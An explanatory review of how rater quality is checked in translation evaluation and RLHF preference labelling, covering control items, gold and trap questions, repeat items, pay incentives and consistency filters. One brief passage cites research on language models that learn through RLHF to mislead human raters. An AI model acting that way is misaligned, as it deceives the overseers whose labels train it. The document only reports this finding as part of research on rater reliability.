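Direct Assessment combines damaged copies and repeats in one test. Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025), in *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, used them separately, with very different results. In their study, 275 people gave about a million ratings of translations from English and Hindi into Indian languages. The raters knew both languages, saw the original sentence, and had scored at least six out of ten on a reading test in English or Hindi.

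Each file of 44 items contained four control items: a good translation, a bad one, and a repeat of each. The good ones were human translations or the output of strong systems. The bad ones were human translations in which software had altered some words, or the output of an older system.

The discernment test keeps a rater only if their average scores for good and bad items differ significantly. The consistency test removes a rater only if the averages of their first and second scores for the bad items differ significantly.

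| Test | Raters who failed | Ratings removed | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discernment | 84 | 147,030 | 14.6% |
| Consistency | 8 | 47,615 | 4.7% |

The design of the tests explains much of the gap, so the gap does not by itself show that these raters were reliable but often unable to tell good translations from bad. A rater passes the discernment test only if there is enough evidence of a difference in their ratings, but fails the consistency test only if there is such evidence, so someone with only a few ratings will usually fail the first and pass the second. Most of the 84 raters had dropped out early, and only 21 had contributed more than 3,000 ratings. Those who failed the discernment test averaged about 1,750 ratings, while those who failed the consistency test averaged nearly 6,000.

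The consistency test also measures something narrower than its name suggests. It uses a paired t-test, which detects a change in the average score and ignores changes that cancel out. Imagine two raters who each score four bad items twice:

| | First and second scores | Average change | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic rater | 20 and 80, 75 and 10, 40 and 50, 60 and 35 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Drifting rater | 40 and 35, 55 and 51, 30 and 24, 62 and 57 | −5 | −12.2 |

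With four pairs, a difference is significant at the 5% level if |t| exceeds 3.18. The test keeps the erratic rater, whose scores are close to useless, and removes the drifting one, who was only slightly stricter the second time. Someone who clicks at random will pass this test about 95% of the time and fail the discernment test about as often. The drifting rater may pass the discernment test easily. The reliability measure in ITU's eGauge procedure handles both cases better because it uses the size of the changes, not their average.

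Even the eight failures may mean little, because a 5% test would flag about 14 of 275 perfectly steady raters by chance. (The paper prints the threshold as 0.5, but that would flag about half of them, so the researchers presumably used 0.05.) Similarly, when Graham and colleagues checked for a significant change between first and second scores on repeated items, they removed only two raters beyond those who had failed the damage test, across all four of their experiments.

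The discernment test works only if the good items are clearly better than the bad ones. Ahsan and colleagues exempted the raters of Kashmiri, Sindhi and Dogri because translation systems handle these languages so poorly that even the "good" items might be bad. The ITU makes an exemption for the filtered double bass for the same reason.

The researchers point out that they discarded far less than WMT's crowd evaluations, which have lost up to 60% of their ratings. The reading test and the better-qualified raters probably helped. But the researchers also used different tests from WMT's, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

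### From the crowd to professional translators

By the early 2020s WMT was moving away from crowd workers. Two 2018 studies, by Läubli and colleagues and by Toral and colleagues, had favoured professional translators because they were better at telling human translations from machine ones. Graham, Haddow and Koehn objected that both studies relied on a few judges who often disagreed.

Freitag and colleagues (2021) then argued for having professionals mark errors in detail. According to Ahsan and colleagues, the paper pointed to low correlations for the ratings WMT had collected from crowd workers. It used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which the rater marks each passage that contains an error and records the error's type and severity. A formula turns the marks into a score. WMT later adopted a quicker version, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which the rater marks errors and their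 severity but not their type, then gives the whole translation a score from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of AI translation evaluators, describes MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards at WMT.

Error marking addresses the remaining weakness of the damaged copies. A rater who has to mark where the translation goes wrong must look for errors like "could" in the sentence about the bridge, and an organiser can check afterwards whether the rater found it. The organiser can't tell from a slider score of 80 whether the rater missed the word or noticed it and thought it minor.

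Human translations have done better under error marking. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human reference was in the winning group in seven of 11 language pairs. A place in that group means only that no system was clearly better, so this result is compatible with the lower 2024 rankings that Kim and colleagues reported. Human translations came last in the crowd study, but that study also used different raters, instructions, languages and systems, so the improvement can't be attributed to error marking alone.

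People who mark translation errors do not agree closely on where they are. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measured the overlap between the passages different raters marked in WMT's 2023 data. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical marks), the raters reached 0.51 at most. They agreed less about minor errors than major ones. On the simpler question of which segments had no errors, one AI model agreed with the human raters better than they agreed with each other. An organiser who failed raters for missing a planted error would therefore need to plant one that professionals reliably find.

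*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators evaluated 60 systems, using ESA for most of the language pairs with human evaluation and MQM for two. For 2026, WMT (2026) planned a contrastive form of ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text together, and planned to do without a human reference in many language pairs. WMT describes the remaining references as machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed, so they can hardly serve as hidden references.

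Damaged copies remain usable, because making them requires only an output to damage. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes the software WMT chose for 2026, which supports them. An organiser can require a rater to score a translation above an intentionally bad one, or to mark a particular error. These requirements can be used in a tutorial, where the rater can't continue until the answer is right, or in an attention check, where the software records a failure without telling the rater. The software also hides the system ranking until the organiser asks for it, to discourage decisions based on early results.

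In a small trial in the same study, the researchers had an AI model write three translations of each text, each with more errors than the last, and ten bilingual people marked the errors and scored the translations. The average scores were 95, 69 and 33, and the raters found 0.5, 3.4 and 6.5 errors per item. The middle version is the closest thing in these experiments to a mid anchor, since it reads as a flawed translation rather than scrambled text. Zouhar and Kocmi were testing their software and didn't use the three versions to screen anyone, but an organiser could use the method to set the difficulty of a control item far more finely than by deleting words at random.

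## Experiments with raters who compare chatbot answers

Raters who compare two chatbot answers usually have only the user's prompt to go by, while translation raters can check the output against a reference or the original sentence. Experiments on control items for chatbot comparisons are few and mostly small, but the labels they collect are the most similar to those that RLHF depends on.

### Two control items among nine

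For *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) hired 90 raters on Prolific to compare answers to risky prompts, such as a request for help smuggling weapons past customs. Each rater picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs, two of which were control items. All the pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences.

For 45 of the raters, these two were gold questions that looked like the other seven. The remaining 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt, which announced an attention check and told them which answer to select. That made them trap questions. The researchers promised everyone a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both control items right. They then compared how raters who passed and raters who failed did on the other seven pairs:

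| Control items | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Trap questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions identify good raters better than trap questions do. This is plausible, because a trap question tests only whether the rater noticed the instruction. In one of the two traps, a user wants to make a former partner feel bad on social media, and the inserted instruction was to select the answer that explains how. A rater who overlooked the instruction and correctly chose the safer answer failed the check. In the other trap, the instruction was to select the safer answer, so a rater who overlooked it could still pass.

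There is too little data to tell whether the gap between passing and failing raters is larger for gold questions than for traps. With seven pairs, each mistake lowers a rater's score by 14.3 points, so the gap was about 0.8 of a pair for gold questions and 0.5 for traps. Even if half the raters in each group had failed, the split that allows the most precise comparison, the standard error of the difference between the two gaps would be about 5 points, and the difference is only 4.1. The 11-point gap for gold questions is harder to attribute to chance, since its standard error is probably 4 or 5 points.

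The raters who failed the gold questions still got 81% of the other pairs right, where guessing would give 50%. Discarding all their labels would lose a lot of useful information.

### When a reward model chooses the answer key

The researchers let a reward model pick the gold questions. It scores both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores into a probability P that people prefer the first. The certainty of the pair is then

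certainty = 2 × |P − 1/2|

With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, P is 73% and the certainty is 0.46. The organiser selects the pairs with the highest certainty. For both pairs in the experiment, a second reward model, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, gave a probability above 99.99%, which means the two scores in each pair differed by at least 9.2.

Liu and colleagues tested the method by comparing the first reward model's choices with the existing labels in six preference datasets. In most of the datasets, the model matched more than 90% of the labels on the 10% of pairs where its confidence was highest. But the labels in one of the six, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4. At 90% agreement, two of 20 gold questions could also have wrong answers, enough to exclude about a fifth of careful raters under a 15% error limit. The researchers suggest that experts review the model's shortlist, which should remove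 many of these mistakes.

Even with expert review, the experiment would favour raters who happen to agree with reward models. The researchers kept an ordinary pair only if a reward model gave the dataset's preferred answer a probability above 90%. "Accuracy" on the seven pairs therefore means agreement with answers that a reward model also scored higher. Raters who agree with the reward models would do well on both the gold questions and the other seven, whether or not they read more carefully. A better test would include close pairs and compare raters with experts who hadn't seen any model's scores.

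Close pairs also matter because, according to the researchers' own theory, control items should resemble the rest of the data as well as have certain answers. Choosing the most certain pairs makes the control items less like the rest of the data, so a rater who reads the obvious pairs properly and guesses on the difficult ones will pass.

### Why a bonus pulls raters towards the pass mark

Liu and colleagues also analyse what happens when a company pays raters a bonus for passing. The company cannot see how much effort a rater makes, so it can only estimate effort from n control items and pay the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The rater knows this rule and chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against work.

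If a rater's effort is fixed and their expected score is safely above the pass mark, their chance of failing by bad luck falls exponentially with the number of control items. But a rater who notices this can work less and still be likely to pass. Suppose a careful rater always gets a control item right and the pass mark is 85%. With 100 items, a rater who is careful on 80% of them and guesses on the rest expects 90 right answers and passes 96% of the time. With 1,000 items, the same rater would be almost certain to pass, and could be careful on only 74% of them and still pass about 97% of the time.

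The company can raise the pass mark to keep effort up, but the rater will again settle just above it. For this reason the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

Ignoring constants, this is 0.047 for 100 items and 0.020 for 400. Under an exponential rate, it would have fallen from 0.047 to about 0.000005. The theory assumes that raters dislike risk and want higher pay if bad luck can lose them the bonus, so the variance costs the company money.

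In the companion paper from February 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show that paying raters in proportion to the share of checks they pass works better than an all-or-nothing bonus. Proportional pay has no pass mark, so raters can't aim to score just above it. The company's loss, relative to seeing effort directly, shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Quadrupling the number of checks cuts the loss to a quarter, compared with about 44% under an all-or-nothing bonus.

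Both results assume that raters know the rule and can judge their own accuracy. These assumptions may fit contractors who do the same job for months better than people who label nine pairs on Prolific. The Prolific experiment can't test the theory because every rater was offered the same bonus and saw the same number of control items.

### Repeat items compared with expert answers

An organiser who doesn't trust a reward model could have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often each rater agrees with the expert. The companion paper compares this method with showing raters some pairs twice. It uses the familiar model in which a rater is careful on a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest.

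Expert answers work badly when the pairs are close. Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer in a pair, and p_e the chance that the expert does. The rater agrees with the expert with probability

1/2 + η × c / 2, where c is the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (p_e − 1/2)

If both lean 90% towards the same answer, c is 0.64, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 82% of the time. If both lean only 60%, c is 0.04, and the rater agrees with the expert 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

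Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of expert checks an organiser would need to distinguish a fully careful rater from a less careful one. For three datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, the minimum was between 100 and 500. It was far lower for a fourth, in which most pairs had a clear winner. These figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes the organiser knows the true preference probabilities. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert might have to recheck several hundred of them. The researchers point out that a company able to afford this could have the experts do the labelling instead.

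With repeat items, the rater gives the same answer twice with probability

1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

δ measures how inconsistent careful raters are when they judge the same item twice. At δ = 0 a careful rater always repeats the first choice, and at δ = 1 the second choice is as likely to differ from the first as to match it. The researchers' error bounds imply that repeat items are more informative than expert answers when 1 − δ is larger than c. In their simulations of pay schemes they set δ to 0.02, so careful raters repeat their choice 99% of the time.

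Real raters may be much less steady. In the three-day test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side 68% of the time. Even if they were fully attentive, 1 − δ would be only 0.36. The table shows the typical error in estimating the share of pairs a rater judges carefully, calculated with the companion paper's information formula for a rater whose true share is 90%.

| How often careful raters repeat their choice | 1 − δ | Typical error with 20 repeat items | Repeat items needed for an error of 0.11 |
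|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.11 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 65 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 0.59 | about 600 |

An error of 0.59 makes the test useless for judging an individual rater. Repeat items might still work better than expert answers on close pairs, since c is also below 0.36 when the expert and the typical careful rater both favor the same answer but would each pick it less than 80% of the time. Showing the repeat sooner would raise consistency, but partly because raters would remember what they clicked.

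A repeat test also measures only the product of η and 1 − δ. A rate of 68% could come from a fully careful rater whose preferences change, or from a rater with perfectly stable preferences who guesses on 64% of pairs. The organiser needs a separate estimate of δ to tell them apart. A rater who always picks the longer answer will look fully careful on a repeat test, although comparing their choices with those of an expert who sometimes prefers the shorter answer would expose the habit. The evidence for repeat items comes from existing datasets and simulations, which leave out such shortcuts.

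Because of the inconsistency in the three-day test, the researchers discarded weak labels instead of raters. They trained and tested their model only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much" better, which left 291 of the 673 pairs with a stated preference.

### Attentive raters and confident errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives an early example of raters who passed an easy check but still missed errors. Crowd workers judged summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by models that are now old. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes replaced an answer with the same model's answer to a different prompt, which served as a low anchor. Raters scored the mismatched answer below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time.

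In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors, and a third judged how assertive and complex the answers were. The researchers also marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

Raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the answers were assertive. Raters reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in a normal tone, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality scores was 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

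Raters also marked the mismatched answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though pairing an answer with the wrong prompt doesn't change its accuracy or consistency. A bad overall impression evidently biased their judgments of specific errors.

To catch this, an organiser could pair a confident wrong answer with a hesitant correct one. For example, one answer might read "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1935" and the other "I believe it opened in 1937, but you may want to check." The organiser can prove that the second is correct. A rater who is swayed by confidence will pick the wrong answer unless they look up the date.

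The findings on fluent answers in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggest that the problem persists. *Aligning to Illusions* cites a paper by Wen and colleagues on language models that learn to mislead people through RLHF. If raters reward errors they can't see, training may produce more of those errors, and attention checks won't reveal this.

### Swapped choices and swapped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* tested choice blindness by asking raters to explain the choice they had just made, on a page that secretly swapped the answer they had chosen with the one they had rejected. Raters noticed only 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none of their four.

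One participant had chosen an explanation linking the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer calling Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9% probably understates how many people noticed something. AI models read the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant said that the answer on the screen wasn't the one they had picked. Anyone who noticed but didn't say so counted as fooled. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also displayed only one answer, without its A or B label, which made the swap harder to notice.

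Each swap came after the rater had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that the original labels were careless. It also included no gold questions, so it is unknown whether raters who pass them would notice more swaps.

The estimate of the effect on reward models comes from a separate simulation that did not use these raters' labels. The researcher reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs, then trained a small and a larger reward model on the altered data. With 10% reversed at random, the small model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. A panel that guessed on a fifth of its pairs would reverse about that many labels, so removing all its careless labels would improve accuracy by less than a point.

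Accuracy does not capture all the damage from wrong labels. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the small model and about 33% for the larger one. With 10% wrong, the small model's choice changed on 11% of test pairs. The correlation between an answer's length and the small model's score also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 with 10% reversed and 0.29 with 30% reversed.

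With half the labels reversed, which makes them equivalent to coin flips, the reward model was no better than chance at picking the best of 64 answers. The top score still rose as the model scored more answers. This happens with any scorer, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of eight. A developer who watches only those scores would see apparent progress.

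Which labels were wrong also mattered. When the researcher reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps, the small model changed its choice on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps changed its choice on 40%. Gold questions chosen for their clear answers check raters on pairs with large gaps, where mistakes seem to do less harm. The simulation exaggerates the difference, though, because it reversed the label on every close pair, while a rater who guessed would get about half of them right.

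### A hypothesis about stress

Control items might also miss changes that affect a whole panel. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long exposure to distressing work changes which answers raters prefer, and may lead them to reward answers that offer immediate and strong emotional validation.

Suppose that 40% of calm raters and 70% of distressed raters prefer a comforting answer to a more practical one. If distressed raters supply 30% of the labels, the comforting answer wins 49% of comparisons. If they supply half, it wins 55%, and the reward model learns to prefer the comforting answer. A larger panel would not correct this, as with any bias that raters share.

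So far this is only a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no measurements of raters. They acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference ranking. A gold question with an obvious answer would detect stress only if the stress made raters careless. Repeating items at the start and end of a shift could detect a gradual change in preferences, but not one already present when the shift began.

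### How close anyone has come to the full design

No known published experiment hides a reference, a low anchor and a mid anchor among chatbot answers, then tests whether excluding raters improves the preference labels. Several studies have used parts of this design.

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) hid a low anchor among working chatbots. Workers on MTurk chatted with six systems in random order and rated each conversation on seven qualities, such as fluency and staying on topic. One system, the deliberately bad one, replied with random lines from other dialogues in which some of the words had been replaced. The researchers kept only the workers who scored the five ordinary chatbots significantly higher than the bad one.

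In two identical runs, 69.5% and 56.0% of workers passed the filter. The chatbots' overall scores in the two runs correlated at 0.969, even though workers chose their own topics. But both sets of scores came from workers who had passed the filter, so the correlation doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

Comparing individual workers is more informative. Correlations between pairs of workers who failed were spread almost evenly across the possible range, while those between pairs who passed were most often 0.6 to 0.7. Some of this difference may be automatic if the correlations include the bad chatbot, because workers had to score it low to pass. The workers who failed spent slightly longer on each conversation than those who passed, so a rule against working too fast would not have identified them.

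The first experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* mixed the datasets' own reference answers with the models' outputs and used mismatched answers as low anchors. Raters preferred the models' outputs to the references, so a MUSHRA-style rule requiring top marks for the reference would have excluded people for a reasonable preference.

*Ready to Speak* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2026) follows the listening-test rules more closely. The researchers trained language models to write answers that sound natural when software reads them aloud, then tested the models on questions to a coffee-shop assistant. In each of 20 trials, raters heard a labelled reference answer and scored four unlabelled ones, including a hidden copy of the reference, from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who scored the hidden copy below 80 on more than a fifth of the trials.

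Five of the 20 submissions failed this rule and another was an accidental duplicate, which left 14 raters. On average, they scored the hidden reference 94.7 and the three systems 68.3, 55.9 and 51.4. The reference's high score is weak evidence that it was the best answer. Every trial included a reminder to score the hidden reference near 100, raters could find it by matching it to the labelled copy, and the researchers had removed those who scored it low too often. The researchers also told raters to judge how natural each answer sounded and to ignore whether it was correct.

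Thonet and colleagues dropped the low anchor because filtering out high frequencies has nothing to do with wording. But their dataset already contained a suitable replacement, since each question has a second answer written to sound bad aloud, with web addresses and compact times such as "6:00 AM". Adding that answer to each trial would have tested whether raters could hear the difference the study was about. It would also have caught anyone who matched the reference and then scored the rest at random.

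## What happens to safety labels when inconsistent raters are removed

Some published datasets include each rater's scores, so researchers can remove raters afterwards and see which labels change. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with ratings of harm. They report that inconsistent raters are more permissive than consistent ones, and that removing them changes the majority verdict on nearly one prompt in five. Both findings depend heavily on how they measured inconsistency.

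### Two datasets that keep individual scores

The first dataset, PRISM, records how much people liked the answers in their own conversations with chatbots. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States scored 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for potential harm, assuming that an AI assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer.

PluriHarms contains many borderline cases by design. An AI model rewrote each of 5,692 seed prompts at 11 levels, from harmless to clearly harmful. On firearms, for example, the mildest version asks about the legal steps for buying a gun, and the most extreme asks for a guide to smuggling guns. An algorithm then selected the 150 prompts, with a target of 64% from the middle three levels.

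The researchers used several of the controls described in earlier sections. They fixed the ends of the scale with two labelled examples, a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and one about trafficking children at 100. They included three trap questions that required a score in a certain range, such as 40 to 60, and excluded the eight of 108 people who failed any of them. Someone clicking at random would pass three such traps about 1% of the time. The researchers also added three plainly harmful prompts, which averaged 92, and three plainly harmless ones, which averaged 7.

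The remaining raters were evidently paying attention, yet they disagreed widely about prompts in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One of the most disputed prompts was a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Raters can't determine where such a prompt belongs from anchors at the two ends of a scale.

### How often raters contradict themselves

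Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions by comparing the scores each person gave to similar prompts. Software converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. The cutoff was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where nobody scored the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences.

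| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Average difference | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |
| Inconsistency rate of the median rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures do not fit together well, because the median rater would be unlikely to have a rate of 56% if only a fifth of pairs were inconsistent. An appendix gives a much larger count at the same cutoff, 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were at least 15 points apart. That agrees better with the rest of the column, so the true rate is probably over half.

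Some of the contradictions are hard to explain as opinions. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone scored an identical answer from the same model differently, and judged that 25 concerned content nobody would have a real preference about. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. In another 14 cases, the score seemed to depend on which consideration came to mind, for example whether a neutral answer about Kanye West was balanced or evasive. These are the researchers' interpretations. Scores may also shift with the quality of the surrounding answers, as they did in the ITU's experiment with good and bad pictures.

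The PluriHarms rate counts some correct ratings as inconsistent. All 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a school records and shares grades, and the second asked what personal details it keeps about pupils. As the researchers expected, raters scored the second higher, by 23 points on average. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons were ones where the rater had correctly scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher.

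The three remaining pairs are a fairer test because each makes the same request in different words. Raters' scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the panel scored the first version 15 points higher on average, so either the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction or they saw a difference that the researchers did not.

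### A consistency measure that favours strict raters

The difference in strictness between consistent and inconsistent raters rests on another measure, which does not use pairs of similar prompts. Three AI models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as criminal activity or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater, and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

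inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same size from that rater's scores

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as among randomly chosen prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the raters at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across all raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65.

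The trouble is that prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores, and PluriHarms deliberately includes requests at many levels of severity. Imagine two raters who score five crime prompts, from mild to extreme, and five harmless prompts:

| | Crime prompts | Harmless prompts | Average score | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 90, 95, 100, 100, 100 | All 0 | 48.5 | 0.01 |
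| Lenient rater | 10, 20, 40, 70, 100 | All 0 | 24 | 1.10 |

The strict rater's ratio is 20 / 2,622 and the lenient rater's is 1,370 / 1,249. Suppose each rater would give exactly the same scores again if they repeated the task tomorrow. Then neither is inconsistent in the ordinary sense, and the lenient rater's scores distinguish better between the crime prompts. But judged by this ratio, the lenient rater looks no better than random. A filter based on it would remove the lenient rater and raise the average harm score.

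The top of the scale is part of the cause, because the strict rater has almost no room above 90 to separate the worst prompts. In the extreme case, a rater who scores everything 100 is perfectly consistent and as strict as possible, although this ratio is undefined for them because both variances are zero. The bottom of the scale has a similar effect. Two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives averaged 6 points each, and only 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. For two questions about finding security flaws in software, which averaged just under 50, the figure was 22%.

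A lenient rater can also bunch scores at the bottom, so limited room on the scale does not always make strict raters look more consistent. The example shows only that a strong negative correlation can arise among perfectly steady raters. How much of the −0.65 correlation arose this way is unknown. Repeating identical prompts would give a clearer answer, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeat items per rater for future projects.

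The researchers acknowledge that even a clean measure of consistency would not establish validity, so their data can't show that the stricter half of the panel gave better labels.

### How many labels change

The researchers next simulated the small panels that labelling projects normally use. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters, classified each score as harmful or not by which side of 50 it fell on, and took the majority verdict. They drew the panels first from all the raters, then from only the more consistent half, and then from only the less consistent half.

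Compared with panels drawn from all raters, the more consistent half gave a different majority label on 17 of 150 prompts, and the less consistent half on 11. The paper's main text says that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of labels, but 17 of 150 is 11.3%. The larger figure seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, it includes 11 labels that changed when the researchers removed the *consistent* raters.

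Any filter that removes half the panel will flip some labels, even if it picks people at random. If 52 of 100 raters call a prompt harmful, most of a random 50 from that panel will say it isn't more than a quarter of the time. The study reports no comparison with random removal. PluriHarms also has far more borderline prompts than most datasets, so the same filter would probably flip fewer labels elsewhere.

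Some of the 17 changes may well be real effects of the filter, given the 13-point gap between the halves. But a developer who wants stricter labels can lower the cutoff from 50 to 40, which is more open and doesn't require discarding half the raters. The researchers leave open whether their filter would improve a trained reward model.

They also found no natural cutoff for removing raters, because the raters' average ratios were spread over a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad raters.

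### Who gets removed

If inconsistent raters were concentrated in particular groups, removing them would disproportionately remove people from those groups. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether age, gender, race, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits or online habits predicted a rater's ratio. None was a useful predictor, but the study had 97 raters and could have missed small effects.

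In their model, theme accounted for about half of the remaining variation in the ratio and the rater for only 11%. The theme differences may partly reflect how varied the prompts on each theme were. Even so, a rater can look consistent on one theme and inconsistent on another, so excluding that rater discards many labels that the measure gives no reason to doubt. Discounting a rater's labels on a single theme would be more precise, if there were enough repeat items to measure consistency on each theme.

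Other exclusion rules may affect groups less evenly. For a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters in the United States judge all 350 conversations. They then removed 19 raters for poor work, including people who were suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. The published counts before and after show who left:

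| Group | Before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

If the rules had affected men and women equally, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. With several groups to compare, that is weak evidence of a real difference, and the men may have been more careless. But a rule against uniform labels can also remove raters who sincerely found every conversation acceptable. In PluriHarms, men tended to give lower harm ratings than women, so such a rule could remove more men even if both sexes were equally careful.

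Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise. An organiser can partly offset the effect of exclusions by replacing each excluded rater with someone from the same group. This preserves the panel's balance of groups but does not restore any unusual opinions the excluded raters held.

### Removing error or removing a minority

One argument for excluding inconsistent raters is that random clicks don't reflect anyone's views. Retaining a careless rater who belongs to a small group doesn't help represent that group, and it makes the group's real views harder to detect. The argument against exclusion is that if the organiser judges raters by how far they depart from the panel, a minority view on a contested question looks the same as an error.

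If removing raters leaves a group out, cases of bias can be missed. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, used simulations to compare the verdicts that different groups of raters would give on the same prompts and images. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 cases of bias that the other raters would have passed as safe. Most safety evaluations collect three to five ratings per item, so such groups are often missing even before any raters are removed. If a group makes up 15% of the pool, a random panel of five will include none of its members 44% of the time.

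A demographically balanced panel is only a partial remedy, because most disagreement is within groups. In PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues tested 13 rater traits and found that ten predicted harm ratings, but together they explained 2.3% of the variation. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated or more liberal people gave lower ones. Adding combinations of traits raised the figure to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%.

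Some of the differences between raters were predictable, however. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 one rater's scores on 100 of the prompts and had it predict that rater's scores on the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when they showed it the panel's averages instead. If raters had departed from the average only through carelessness, their own scores would not have improved the predictions. Some of the improvement may simply reflect how strict or lenient each rater was overall.

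Whether a developer should remove unusual raters depends partly on why it hired them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as a jury does, because they were chosen to represent the public. In that case the developer has a reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.

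| Role | Example of a question | Whom to choose | Is agreement a sign of good labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of medicine correct? | People with relevant expertise | Yes |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No |
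| Authority | Should the model take a side in this political dispute? | A random, representative sample | No |

Removing raters who disagree with the designers makes sense in the first role but defeats the purpose of the last two. Coyne argues that developers often mix the roles without noticing. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, said they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and chose raters partly by agreement with the researchers. But they also asked candidates how well they could recognise sensitive speech for various groups, which treats raters as sources of independent knowledge. Mixing the roles does more harm when a developer wants to learn the public's views but drops people who disagree. Coyne links this to "majoritarian collapse", in which minority preferences disappear from the result.

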